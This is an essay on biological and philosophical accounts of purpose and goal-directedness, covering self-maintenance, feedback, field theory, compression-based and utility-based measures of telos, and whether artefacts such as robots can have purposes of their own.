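1. Several kinds of molecule catalyse one another's formation. On its own, this reaction would continue until it ran out of raw material or the catalysts drifted apart.
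2. The reaction also produces a by-product whose molecules tend to assemble into a closed shell, as the protein coats of viruses do.
3. Since the by-product is most concentrated near the catalysts, shells tend to form around them.
4. A closed shell keeps the catalysts in and the raw material out. The reaction stops, but the catalysts stay together.
5. If something breaks the shell where there is raw material, the reaction starts again. It makes more catalysts and more shell molecules, which close into one or more new autogens.

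The autogen can therefore repair itself and even reproduce, although it has no genes and is inert most of the time. The small cell, by contrast, falls apart if its processes stop for long.

Miguel García-Valdecasas and Deacon argued in the journal *Synthese* in 2024 that the autogen shows how constraints can represent ends. Someone who acts on purpose has a general kind of result in mind beforehand, and this guides her choice of means. They think something similar is true of the autogen. Before any damage occurs, the way its two processes limit each other determines what kind of structure will form afterwards, though not which molecules will be in it. The constraints exist before the end does, so the explanation needs no backward causation.

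"Represent" seems too strong a word for the simplest autogen. The discussion of teleosemantics suggests that a representation should be able to be wrong, and an autogen that breaks open where there is no raw material hasn't mistaken one thing for another. Deacon also describes a version whose shell weakens when raw-material molecules stick to it, so it tends to open where conditions are good. A useless molecule of a similar shape could open that shell at the wrong time, which looks more like an error.

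The autogen can at least be tested. A chemist who built one could break its shells and check whether the new ones can also repair themselves. She could then replace the by-product with one that doesn't form shells. If catalysis alone preserved the system just as well, Deacon would be wrong that coupling catalysis to shell formation is what preserves it.

### Goals as constraints on behaviour

An autogen can re-form, but it doesn't seek anything. Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea of self-maintenance to behaviour, starting with habits. When an animal repeats a habit, it strengthens the nerves and muscles that make the habit likely. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. A web of habits is different, because each habit can help or harm the web's chances of continuing. The body supports this web, but the web also has its own conditions of survival.

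Barandiaran and Rama describe a goal as a *second-order constraint*. An animal's learned patterns of movement constrain its muscles, and a goal constrains how the animal combines and adjusts those patterns. They also describe goals as attractors, which are states that a system tends towards from many starting points, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

Barandiaran and Rama don't think that every attractor is a goal. If every attractor were a goal, any state an animal ended up in would count as its goal, so it could never fail, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die. Ordinary attractors also stay in place once the system reaches them, whereas someone who has had a drink stops looking for one. They therefore compare behaviour to a ball on an elastic sheet. The ball's movement reshapes the slopes that guide it, and the slopes change again when it reaches the goal.

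They propose three requirements that behaviour must meet to be goal-directed:

- It starts in relation to the goal. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note wasn't walking down the street in order to find it, but she does bend down in order to pick it up.
- The agent can adjust it along the way, by correcting for small disturbances or by finding another method when something blocks the first.
- Its success or failure affects what the agent does next. After success, the agent moves on. After failure, it tries again with changes, tries something else, or gives up and turns to another goal.

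A faulty washing machine that repeats the same cycle indefinitely fails the third requirement. Goals are also nested. Someone who wants ginger ale at a party may try the fridge, then the pantry, then a shop. If she finds none, she may settle for iced tea, because she wanted the ginger ale to quench her thirst.

Barandiaran and Rama test these requirements on a mistake that Jean Piaget observed in infants aged about 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A, and the infant finds it there. After at least three trials, the experimenter hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant reaches for A again. They argue that the infant's memory of its earlier movements pulls it towards A, while its short-term memory of the toy pulls it towards B. The mistake occurs because parts of the infant's present behaviour fail to coordinate, so Barandiaran and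 Rama can identify it as a mistake without citing evolutionary history.

Barandiaran and Rama's evidence fits the requirements but is incomplete. When experimenters moved a box as infants went towards it, the infants changed direction. Infants also look at the adults more after searching in the wrong place, which suggests that they expected to find the toy. But Barandiaran and Rama found no study of this task that used obstacles, and they rely on private reports from psychologists for cases where infants fail at A and go straight on to B. Such a change of method after failure would be some of the best evidence for their account, and it should be easy to collect.

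The requirements are only necessary conditions, and a well-made robot might meet many of them. Barandiaran and Rama therefore also require that the goals belong to an agent whose existence is precarious. Whether an artefact could be such an agent is a separate question.

### From self-maintenance to agency

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, consider recovery from disturbances too weak a test of agency. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable, but the standards for their stability have different origins. To avoid treating all of these alike, they distinguish four conditions:

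- **Autonomy:** the system regenerates its own constraints while exchanging matter with its surroundings.
- **Goal-directedness:** it maintains itself in ways that favour its continued viability.
- **Agency:** it changes how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen.
- **Open-endedness:** it rebuilds the variables, sensors, means of action and norms that define what its future viability consists in.

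López-Díaz and Gershenson derive weaker kinds of organisation by deleting relations from a formal diagram of a self-producing system. Some of the resulting diagrams contain others, but some can't be ranked against each other. They therefore don't regard the four conditions as successive levels or as stages of evolution.

Each condition could be tested in its own way. For autonomy, an experimenter could destroy one of the system's constraints and see whether the system rebuilds it. For goal-directedness, she could disturb the system and see whether its responses tend to keep it viable. For agency, the system would have to respond before the disturbance. A cell would pass if it began storing sugar at a signal that usually precedes a shortage, but not if it only slowed down when sugar ran out. For open-endedness, she would need to find that the system had developed a new way of sensing or acting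 that changed what it needed in order to do well.

This use of "agent" is narrower than the one in this report. A bacterium that climbs a sugar gradient is goal-directed by López-Díaz and Gershenson's definition, but whether it is also an agent depends on whether comparing the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago counts as anticipation. They call their list of experimental signs provisional, and it probably needs the most work on borderline cases like this.

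The free-energy approach, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, starts from persistence in general. A system that persists stays within a limited range of states, as a fish stays in water. Its sensory states *s* therefore tend to be unsurprising, where surprise is −log *p*(*s*) and *p*(*s*) is the probability of those states under a model of how the system normally lives. Free energy is never smaller than this surprise, so a system that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low, and supporters describe perception and action as ways of doing this. López-Díaz and Gershenson object that the approach covers too much. Pendulums, power grids and candles may all have suitable statistical descriptions, and the systems that produce their own boundaries and constraints can't be identified from the mathematics alone. They still use the approach for modelling once they have other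 grounds for thinking that a system does produce them. Their objection is fair if the aim is to say what has a purpose, since a description that fits almost every persisting system can't distinguish a fish from a pendulum.

### Offspring and self-sacrifice

A mother's milk keeps her infant alive, but making it uses her energy and does nothing to maintain her body. The simplest version of the organisational account therefore implies that feeding the infant is not a function of her milk glands. It also implies that eggs, sperm and everything else that serves only reproduction have no function, which is unacceptable in a theory of biological function.

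Cristian Saborido, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno replied in 2011 that an organisation can continue from parent to offspring. A mother's milk helps maintain an organisation of the same kind in her daughter, who may grow milk glands herself. On this wider view, the glands contribute to an organisation that produces more milk glands.

Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argued in 2016 that this reply makes the account historical. The daughter has milk glands because her mother's glands fed her, which has the same structure as Wright's analysis, where a thing is there because of what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia presents this as a challenge to the claim that the organisational account is distinct from theories based on history. Mossio and Saborido answered that closure describes a network of mutual dependence without regard to time, and that the relevant system isn't a line of ancestors.

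Artiga and Martínez seem right that the account has Wright's structure. It probably had that structure even before it included offspring, because the small cell has enzymes today partly because earlier enzymes did their job. But this doesn't make it a selected-effects account. It requires only that a trait's effects helped to keep the organisation going, so a population of identical cells could have organisational functions without any selection. The objection therefore undermines the account's claim to do without history more than its claim to do without selection.

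Self-sacrifice is a more serious problem for the organisational account. An *E. coli* cell that bursts to release its toxin destroys its own organisation and leaves no offspring to continue it. On the selection account, the toxin can have the function of killing competitors, because relatives that carry the same genes benefit. A defender of the organisational account could treat the whole colony as the self-maintaining system. Mossio and Bich allow that systems larger than an organism, such as symbioses and ecosystems, might have closure. But the colony itself would need constraints that depend on one another, and sharing genes isn't enough for that. If the colony lacks closure, the bursting cell succeeds on the selection account, because one of its parts does what selection favoured it for, but fails completely on the organisational account, because it doesn't maintain itself.

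Nahas proposes a broader standard than survival. He argues that agents pursue a *way of life*, made up of many goal-directed activities that fit together over the life cycle. By this standard, a Pacific salmon could succeed as a salmon even though spawning kills it. This seems closer to how biologists think about salmon, but it is less precise than closure. Nahas acknowledges that the approach he builds on may leave it unclear which systems it applies to.

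## Can a purpose be read off a system's behaviour?

Someone who watches a bacterium drift towards sugar can say what its goal is without knowing its ancestry or chemistry. According to the selection account, the cell's purpose depends on its ancestors, and according to the self-maintenance account, it depends on how the cell's parts sustain one another. Some other philosophers, as well as engineers and computer scientists, start from the behaviour. Some hold that a system has a goal if it moves towards an outcome in the right way, and others hold that it has a goal if goals give the best description of what it does. If either approach also worked for purposes, an observer could find a thing's telos by watching it.

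### Feedback, and a marble in a bowl

In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow explained goal-directed behaviour by *negative feedback*, in which a system detects how far it is from a target and acts to reduce the distance. A homing torpedo, for example, steers towards the noise of a ship. If a current pushes it to the left, the noise comes from its right, so it turns right. Each turn responds to a sound that has already arrived, so no future event has to cause a present one. The explanation also treats animals and machines alike, which suited the new science of cybernetics, the study of control in both.

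But feedback requires signals from the target, and some goals have no target that can send them. Okasha mentions a salmon whose home stream has dried up. The salmon is still trying to get there, even though it can't use signals from the stream to correct its course.

The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy thought that feedback also failed to explain how embryos regulate their development or how wounds heal. *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"* recounts that he attributed these abilities to organisms being open systems, which exchange matter with their surroundings. An open system can reach the same end state from different starting points without any sensor. A bath with the tap running and the plug out settles at the same depth whether it starts full or empty, because deeper water drains faster.

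The bath is a problem for anyone who wants to define goals by behaviour, since nobody thinks it is trying to reach that depth. In 1977 the philosopher Ernest Nagel defended an account that has to deal with such cases. He made goal-directedness a property of how a system's parts are organised, whether or not the system has a mind, and identified two marks of it:

- **Plasticity:** the system can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points.
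- **Persistence:** the system keeps heading for the goal despite disturbances, because it makes internal adjustments. (This has nothing to do with the persistence of an agent or a design, which is its continued existence.)

Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90 per cent. People pass more urine after drinking a lot of water and less after sweating heavily.

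A marble in a bowl also seems to show both marks. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and it rolls back if nudged. To exclude it, Nagel added a requirement he called *orthogonality*, which is roughly that the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary independently. The marble fails this requirement because its distance from the bottom determines the force that pulls it back. In the body, a doctor can inject the hormone that makes the kidneys retain water, which triggers the correction even when the blood has not lost water.

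Okasha calls this requirement somewhat obscure, and it is hard to make precise. Physical law determines how the brain and kidneys respond to dilute blood, given their actual structure, just as it determines how the marble moves in a bowl of a certain shape. Nagel needs a reason to treat the kidneys' structure as a mechanism that could have been different, but the bowl's shape as only a condition under which the law operates.

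Okasha thinks no version of the account has managed to exclude the marble, pick out a single goal for each process, and allow for goals that a system never reaches. He thinks all three failures arise because a system's actual behaviour fits too many goals.

### Mayr's program

Ernst Mayr looked for the difference inside the system, in the evolved program that he thought guides a goal-directed process. He accepted that feedback often helps an animal reach its goal, but thought that it only makes the process more precise, and that the process is goal-directed because the program sets it going. The marble has no program. Mayr used the word *teleomatic* for processes like the marble's, such as a rock falling or hot iron cooling, which reach an end simply by following physical laws. He also allowed for learning by distinguishing closed programs, whose instructions are fixed, from open ones, which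 an animal's experience can modify.

Nagel objected that the program view counts too much behaviour as goal-directed. The knee reflex follows a program if anything does, but a person whose leg jerks under a doctor's hammer isn't pursuing anything. He also objected that nobody can observe the program, so people must identify goals in some other way. Okasha rejects the second objection because it confuses how people recognise a thing with what makes it the thing it is. For example, doctors can recognise measles by its rash, even though an illness is measles only if the measles virus causes it.

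Okasha rejects the idea of a genetic program, but he agrees with Mayr that if goal-directed processes really have something in common, it must lie in their inner workings. He suggests that they share an inner state that represents the goal. This fits animals that compare the represented goal with their actual state and act to reduce the difference. Whether it fits a tadpole's development is less clear, because the tadpole's genes would have to represent a frog.

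### Guidance from outside

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, argue that the guidance comes from outside the system. They point out that a bacterium has no information about where the sugar is until a sugar gradient supplies it. Without the gradient, its receptors and flagella can't take it in any particular direction.

Babcock and McShea call the gradient a *field*, a large physical structure that influences smaller things anywhere inside it. The sound around a ship is another field, and so is an advertising campaign, which affects customers wherever they come across it. Fields explain both of Nagel's marks, plasticity and persistence. The gradient guides the bacterium from any starting point because it extends over the whole area, and it can still guide the cell back after a grain of sand knocks it off course. Unlike Nagel, Babcock and McShea treat these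 marks as signs of goal-directedness and not as its definition.

They also think that a thing can't be trying to do something if it is bound to succeed. Acorns aim at becoming oaks, but squirrels eat most of them. On their view, failure is possible because of "freedom" from a particular field, which can come from three sources. Something of similar size may bump into the thing, as the grain of sand does. A second field may overlap the first, as when wind blows a beach ball against a river's current. Or the cause may lie inside the thing, as when a bacterium's own chemistry makes it tumble and set off in a random direction. All three are possible even if past events determine everything that happens.

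People and animals also contain fields, such as hormones that circulate through the body and guide its tissues. According to *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024), the number and depth of these internal fields determine how much agency something has. A person would therefore have more agency than a torpedo, though both follow fields.

Field theory is right that a sugar gradient helps direct *E. coli*, but it seems to overstate the gradient's role. A drop of oil in the same water doesn't move towards the sugar, and *E. coli* swims away from some chemicals. The gradient explains which direction has more sugar, but only the cell's chemistry explains why the cell swims that way.

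Gravity is also a field on this theory. Babcock and McShea say that it directs a billiard ball into a pocket, so presumably they must also say that it directs a marble to the bottom of a bowl. They seem willing to accept this result. In a later paper, McShea and Babcock reject the idea that living things are teleological and nonliving ones aren't.

In *Living systems are targeted* (2025), Deacon's co-author Miguel García-Valdecasas objects that field theory counts too many physical processes as teleological. He calls a process *terminal* if its end is just increasing entropy, as when iron cools to room temperature. A *targeted* process uses such tendencies to keep something away from that end. A cell, for example, burns sugar, which increases entropy overall, but uses some of the energy to repair itself. Living things also generate some of the guidance they follow. García-Valdecasas suggests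 that field theorists could adopt his distinction.

Adopting it would exclude the marble, but it would probably also exclude the torpedo, one of field theory's standard examples, because the torpedo does nothing to maintain itself. What remained would be close to the self-maintenance account, and an observer would again have to investigate how a system stays in existence before saying that it had a purpose. Field theorists also still need to explain what counts as a directing field, according to the Templeton Foundation's grant description, *Purpose Agency and Field Theory*.

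### Do goal-directed processes have anything in common?

Nagel and Mayr disagreed about what makes a process goal-directed, but both assumed that something does. Okasha suspects that the resemblance between goal-directed processes comes from human observers, partly because the processes work so differently. A tadpole turns into a frog, an injured salamander regrows its leg, and a salmon finds its home stream. Each reaches its endpoint reliably, but the explanations are quite different, and understanding one doesn't help a biologist understand the others. Okasha thinks that if these processes share no inner mechanism, they aren't a *natural kind*, a group of things that belong together in nature, as samples of gold do.

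Human behaviour makes the group even more mixed. People often drop a goal as soon as it becomes difficult, or forget it and do something else, so they aren't especially persistent. Okasha thinks philosophers include human action because it comes from a conscious aim, not because it resembles the regulation of body temperature.

Behaviour can also suggest the wrong mechanism. *Portia* spiders hunt other spiders, and when something blocks the direct route, they look around carefully and then take a detour, even if they lose sight of the prey. Experiments show that at each moment the spider follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision, which happens to lead it along a good route. Someone who inferred from the detour that the spider had planned it would be wrong, though the spider still has a goal in the broad sense, since it adjusts its path to reach the prey.

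*Mind Everywhere*, contrary to Okasha's sceptical view, defends a mentalistic account of goals in living things. It argues that genetic programs, adaptations and fields can't adequately explain recent experiments on tissues whose cells communicate electrically. This account would unify goal-directed processes by attributing something like mind to all of them, but Okasha's tadpole example makes that hard to accept.

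### The intentional stance and the shortest description

Daniel Dennett offers a way to attribute goals to systems without assuming that they share a mechanism. An observer takes the *intentional stance* towards a system when she predicts its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. For example, someone playing chess against a computer can expect it to protect its queen without knowing anything about its code. On Dennett's view, the only question is whether treating the computer this way is useful, and it is a mistake to ask whether it really wants to protect the queen in some further sense.

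Some biologists take a similar view. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* supports "weak" teleology, which treats goals as a useful shorthand for processes that physics and chemistry could in principle explain completely. Biologists can use the shorthand to form hypotheses about how a system works. "Strong" teleology concerns things that only goals could explain, and the article places it outside biology.

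If the stance works for some systems and not others, something about those systems should explain why. In his dialogue with colleagues, John Wentworth uses the example of a jigsaw puzzle. He guesses that many kinds of alien mind would look at the pieces and think they were supposed to fit together, and he asks what pattern all those minds would be noticing.

His answer is about *compression*, which means describing something in fewer symbols than it would take to list every detail. Sometimes the shortest program that generates a description of a thing has this form:

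argmax over *x* of objective(*x*), subject to constraints(*x*)

"Argmax" means the option that scores highest. Wentworth says that if a program of this form is much shorter than programs of other forms, the thing is well modelled as optimised for that objective.

Steve Petersen tests the idea with driftwood. Suppose he spends decades collecting pieces that happen to fit together into an almost solid sphere. Wentworth says that the pieces acquire a purpose when Petersen gathers them into a pile, because the pile has a short description as wood chosen to fit together. Wentworth would say the same of a pile that washed up by chance, just as Kumar says that a swamp heart is for pumping. On this view, purpose comes in degrees, because the description saves fewer bits as the pieces move further apart, until they look like any other driftwood.

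Petersen points out that a rock is compressible too, since the laws of physics and the conditions in which it formed determine its shape. The shortest description of anything may be the initial state of the universe plus the laws of nature. Physicists can also state many of those laws as optimisation problems, because a planet or a ray of light follows a path that makes a certain quantity stationary, often the smallest possible. Wentworth replies that a further objective should be judged by how much it shortens the description, *given what the observer already knows*. Someone who knows physics learns nothing about a rock from being told that it obeys physical laws, but she still doesn't know which pieces are in the driftwood pile.

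Wentworth's example of a real system that an objective compresses is a neural network trained to play Go. Sending someone the network's layout and training objective, plus whatever those leave undetermined, would take a shorter message than sending every number in the network. The undetermined part would include a lot of random noise from how the training began. Wentworth adds that real things are rarely the best possible, so the description might need to specify something good enough rather than a strict maximum.

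Observers who know different things may therefore find different purposes in the same object. Kumar likes this feature because it gives an objective answer about which patterns are real, relative to a starting point that may be arbitrary. Petersen notes that once the starting point is fixed, the compression is available whether or not anyone uses it. Such a purpose is less than intrinsic, but it isn't simply a matter of opinion.

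### The telos margin

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* turns a similar idea into a quantity. Biologically minded writers often say that people carry out a collection of adaptations rather than maximise a utility function, a single score that ranks outcomes. But the essay observes that any behaviour maximises some utility function, since one can always be defined that gives full marks for doing exactly that. The distinction therefore depends on whether a utility function describes the behaviour *more simply*.

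The essay defines an agent's telos as follows:

telos margin = (*K*(*B*) + *C*) − (*K*(*U*) + *S*)

- *K*(*B*) is the behaviour complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that acts as the agent does.
- *C* is the fixed cost of converting a behaviour into a utility function that simply rewards it.
- *K*(*U*) is the length of a utility function that makes the agent's behaviour optimal.
- *S* is the cost of picking out this behaviour from all the others that *U* makes optimal. It equals −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of probability that the behaviour has among them when simpler programs count as more probable.

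The second bracket uses whichever utility function makes the total smallest. The term *S* penalises trivial utility functions. For example, a function that scores every outcome zero is extremely short, but it makes every behaviour optimal. It therefore doesn't narrow down which behaviour the agent has, so *S* is almost as large as *K*(*B*) and the description saves almost nothing.

According to the essay, a machine that does whatever it takes to make paperclips has an enormous margin, because its behaviour is complicated but its utility function only has to recognise paperclips. A pocket calculator has hardly any, since "give the right answer to each sum" is no simpler as a goal than as a procedure. People are somewhere in between.

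A commenter objects that some behaviour fits no utility function. An agent that always moves from state A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A seems to prefer each state to the one before, so no consistent ranking of the states can explain its behaviour. The essay's author answers that the utility functions in the essay score whole histories, and a history in which B always follows A can score higher than one in which it doesn't. This answer is correct, but it also shows that saying some utility function fits an agent's behaviour means little.

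### A goal on a grid

An invented example shows what a goal can save. An agent lives on an open 8 by 8 grid and moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. Its goal is the top left corner, and it always takes a shortest route there. When two moves are equally good, it chooses between them in no particular pattern.

| What the description contains | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| A table giving one of 4 moves for each of 63 cells | 63 × 2 = 126 |
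| The goal, as one of 64 cells | 6 |
| The choice between two equally good moves in 49 cells | 49 × 1 = 49 |

The agent needs no move in the corner, which leaves 63 cells. In the 14 that share a row or column with the corner, only one move is best. In the other 49, left and up are equally good. Specifying the goal and which of the two moves the agent makes in each of those 49 cells takes 55 bits, 71 fewer than the table.

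But the 55-bit description also needs a planner, a program that works out which moves are best for reaching the goal. The 71 bits saved would hold only about nine characters of ordinary text, so on a grid this small the table may well be shorter overall. On a grid of 64 by 64 cells, the saving before counting the planner is 4,209 bits, which leaves plenty of room for a short one.

The telos margin doesn't count the length of the planner, because the utility function only has to make the behaviour optimal, not compute it. This causes a problem for agents that plan, because the margin compares the utility function with the *shortest* program for the behaviour, and that program may itself be a planner plus a goal. On the larger grid, naming the goal and settling the ties takes 3,981 bits. If the planner takes 400 bits, some program of about 4,381 bits produces the behaviour, so *K*(*B*) can't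 be much more than that. Subtracting the 3,981 bits leaves a margin of at most about 400 bits plus *C*, rather than 4,209.

In general, if a planner of length *P* can work out the agent's behaviour from *U* and the *S* bits that settle the rest, then *K*(*B*) is at most about *P* + *K*(*U*) + *S*, and the margin is at most about *P* + *C*. The paperclip machine may respond differently to millions of situations, but its shortest program doesn't have to list every response, so having more responses doesn't by itself increase its margin. The margin may be large if planning in the real world takes a long program, but then it measures how complicated the planning is more than how purposeful the machine is.

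Counting the planner's length as part of the utility function's wouldn't help, because the planner and goal together would be just one more program for the behaviour, and so couldn't be shorter than the shortest one. Wentworth's proposal avoids this by comparing programs that contain an argmax with programs that don't. A planner plus a goal can be shorter than every program of a different form. But the result then depends on what counts as a different form, as the open grid shows. The rule "go left or up, and use the list when you can do both" mentions no goal, and it is about as short as a planner. To find out whether the agent is heading for the corner, an experimenter would have to put up walls or move the goal and see whether it still took the shortest route. This test relies on what the agent would do in other circumstances, as biologists' tests of the *Portia* spider did.

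### Any behaviour can look optimal

A mathematical result makes the difficulty more general. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs and wants to know whether she can treat it as an ideally rational agent. She invents an environment that the system might believe it is in and an event that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if the system's responses give success the highest possible chance of happening at least once.

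They show that every system has a permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, if success never depends on what the system does, then anything it does is optimal. Every deterministic system also has an interpretation under which its behaviour is the *only* optimal one. The theorist can say the system believes that doing anything else would permanently ruin its chances of success. A stone lying still, for example, can be interpreted as an agent that believes it must not move. A system that behaves randomly has no such interpretation, because mixing several options is optimal only if each option is just as good by itself.

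So an observer can't show that something is an agent just by finding a goal that it pursues perfectly. McGregor and colleagues say that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to rank interpretations, and they doubt that the kind applied to the convinced stone would ever be useful. They suspect that the answer lies in the limits on what a system can remember or compute. A driver with no memory who needs the second of two identical exits will always fail if he follows a fixed rule, because he will either leave at the first exit or never leave. Choosing at random gives him a chance, so behaviour that looks aimless may make sense as the best that an agent with his limits can do.

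In their framework, an observer who sees only an agent's behaviour also can't work out its beliefs separately from its goals. Suppose a lost hiker has called for help and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the call got through. She lights a fire anyway, because her actions matter only if the call failed, in which case she needs the fire. Someone who saw only her behaviour could equally well conclude that she was certain the call had failed.

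### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

Other researchers narrow the question by fixing a goal in advance. In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed that a system is goal-directed towards a given utility function to the extent that assuming it optimises that function lets us predict its decisions well. A mouse in a maze is least goal-directed towards the cheese if it moves at random, and most goal-directed if it always makes the one best move towards the cheese.

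Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can be objective. They first consider the mouse without any cheese. Every route is then equally good, so MacDermott and colleagues' measure can't distinguish a mouse searching for cheese from one wandering about. The measure is zero whenever a system can't affect the outcome, which is sensible for a stone, but a mouse may search for cheese that isn't there, like the salmon looking for its vanished stream. An experimenter could detect the mouse's goal by putting some cheese back, but she would again be going beyond what the mouse did.

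Their most persuasive objection is about how precisely to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something yellow, or just to stop being hungry. Each test rules out some of these, but there is always a more precise description to consider. If a second mouse is competing for the cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, and each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. The calculations quickly become too large, but this practical problem only makes the goals hard to measure and doesn't show that the mice have none.

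Looking inside a system doesn't necessarily reveal its purpose. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, and that very different internal states can produce the same goal. The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because the networks only sorted data points and didn't pursue anything over time, and a better method of reading the numbers might have succeeded.

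Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a system fits a particular model, rather than a property the system has by itself. They seem right, but it doesn't follow that the measure is subjective. A car's speed also depends on what it is measured against, yet two people who measure it against the same road get the same answer. Researchers who agree on a set of possible goals and a range of tests can likewise be right or wrong about whether a mouse prefers cheese to bread. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to measures used in this way, as long as researchers make their assumptions clear, but they would prefer to simulate several agents together and observe when goal-directed behaviour emerges.

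### What a system is supposed to do

Even a perfect measure of goals would leave out part of what people mean by a purpose. Near the end of the dialogue, Petersen wonders whether the compression account captures what it means to be "supposed to" do something. An observer may describe a heart very briefly as something optimised for pumping. Saying that the heart is supposed to pump, and has failed if it doesn't, seems to be a further claim.

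Compression can reveal a system's purpose even when the system is defective. A heart with a hole in it still has chambers, valves and muscle that are easiest to describe as a pump, so its shortest description may be "a pump, except for the hole", which identifies both the purpose and the defect. This can work even for a heart that has never pumped, whereas an account based only on behaviour can't identify that heart's purpose.

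But an exception to a pattern isn't always a failure. An ellipse is a good short description of a planet's orbit, and nobody calls it a failure when the pull of other planets makes the orbit depart slightly from the ellipse. A defender of the account could reply that the heart's description contains an objective and the ellipse doesn't. However, an astronomer who didn't know that physical laws have an optimising form might find that the best way to compress the orbit also used an objective. She would then have to say that the planet had a purpose until she learned more physics.

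The choice of circumstances raises the same problem. A commenter on the dialogue notes that a heart is supposed to pump only within a narrow range of temperatures and blood chemistry, and that a hammer isn't for jamming the gears of a machine, even if it does that when someone drops it there. An observer who sees a heart stop in freezing water can't tell from its behaviour whether it has failed or is outside the conditions in which it is supposed to work.

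Kumar suggests that the standard comes from what people care about. Hearts work for pumping, and people care about things that depend on pumping, so hearts are supposed to keep working under the conditions that matter to those people. This explains why a stopped heart is a failure and a disturbed orbit isn't. But it makes the standard depend on the people who apply it, so a wild bacterium would have no standard to meet unless someone cared how it did.

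## Can something built or trained have a purpose of its own?

People set the standard for a hammer and can change it. Suppose a carpenter retires and uses her hammer only to hold a door open. In the dialogue by johnswentworth and colleagues, Petersen thought what such a hammer is for depends on its owner's intentions, while Kumar thought its function is a fact about the hammer itself.

As Petersen restates Kumar's view, the hammer would be very helpful for driving nails, fairly helpful as a doorstop, and not much help to someone trying to stay afloat. This is true whatever the owner intends. But the view gives the hammer too many purposes to set a standard for judging it. The hammer would also be good for breaking windows, yet a hammer that fails to break one isn't defective.

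Petersen tests whether a function is "for itself" by asking whether it benefits the thing that performs it. A hammer fails this test because it gains nothing from driving nails. But Petersen admits that he doesn't know exactly where to draw the boundary. Some philosophers think that the tools a person relies on can be part of her mind. If the hammer were part of the carpenter, its work would benefit the whole it belonged to, as a heart's work benefits the body.

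Daniel Dennett described a similar case involving a machine that can make mistakes. A coin tester in an American vending machine is for accepting quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, where certain quarter-balboa coins have the same size, weight and metal as an American quarter. The tester still accepts the same coins, but now the quarter-balboa is the right coin and accepting an American quarter is a mistake. Dennett thinks that if the Panamanian owner chose the tester because it could detect quarter-balboas, its purpose changed before it received any. By the same reasoning, the hammer became a doorstop when the carpenter chose it for that job, although nothing inside it changed.

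### The case for a line between organisms and machines

Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, argues that machines and organisms have completely different kinds of purpose. A machine works towards an end outside itself, which is useful to its maker or user, while an organism acts on its own behalf to maintain its organisation. In an example he borrows from Peter McLaughlin, an elephant's heart pumps for the good of the elephant, while the pump in an air conditioner helps the machine to work, but the machine is good for its owner. Nicholson concludes that a whole machine has a function and a whole organism doesn't, although a farmer can give a cow a function by putting it to use.

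He also thinks organisms relate to their parts differently than machines do. Someone has to make a machine's parts before assembling them, and a clock made with larger gears will be larger. An organism's parts form as it grows, and the whole affects how they turn out. In experiments on newts in the 1940s, embryos with five sets of chromosomes grew unusually large cells. Only one to three of these cells formed the wall of a kidney duct at any point, compared with three to five in a normal embryo, yet the ducts came out the same size.

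A thermostat or a homing torpedo corrects itself much as an animal does, but Nicholson doesn't think behaviour alone can show what kind of purpose a system has. An organism has to keep working to exist, whereas a torpedo still exists when someone switches it off, so an organism's activity matters to the organism itself.

This argument is too strong as it stands, because frozen human embryos can stay inactive for years and then develop normally, and some bacteria form dormant spores. The difference is clearer over longer periods, since a reactivated spore can repair its own damage, while somebody else has to mend the torpedo. So the distinction depends on whether the system maintains itself, not on whether it can ever stop.

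Nicholson's account allows something built to have a purpose of its own, because it doesn't require organisms to have a natural origin. He accepts that a cell biologists built from scratch would act on its own behalf if it produced and repaired its own parts. If they built it to digest spilled oil, that purpose would be derived from theirs, but on his view the cell would also have the purpose of maintaining itself.

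### Dennett's survival machine

Dennett rejects the distinction altogether. He imagines a person who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and plans to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. She builds a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger. Because she will be unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans. It may have to form alliances with other robots, and one of them might persuade it to abandon its mission.

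If artefacts have only derived purposes, then all the robot's purposes come from its owner's. The biologist Richard Dawkins called organisms "survival machines" for their genes. Dennett argues that if the robot's purposes are derived because it exists to preserve its owner, then human purposes are derived too, because people exist to preserve their genes. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls being surprised that philosophers dismissed this idea as too radical, since he considered the biology behind it uncontroversial.

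The biology doesn't establish Dennett's conclusion that human purposes are derived, because purposes that come from evolution can still be original. Dennett says that genes can't reason or represent anything, and that natural selection has no foresight, so neither is an agent whose purposes people could inherit. He still reaches this conclusion because he thinks human purposes depend on selection in the way that the coin tester's purpose depends on its owner's choice. In both cases, he says, if two interpretations of what something is for are equally well supported, no further fact makes one of them correct.

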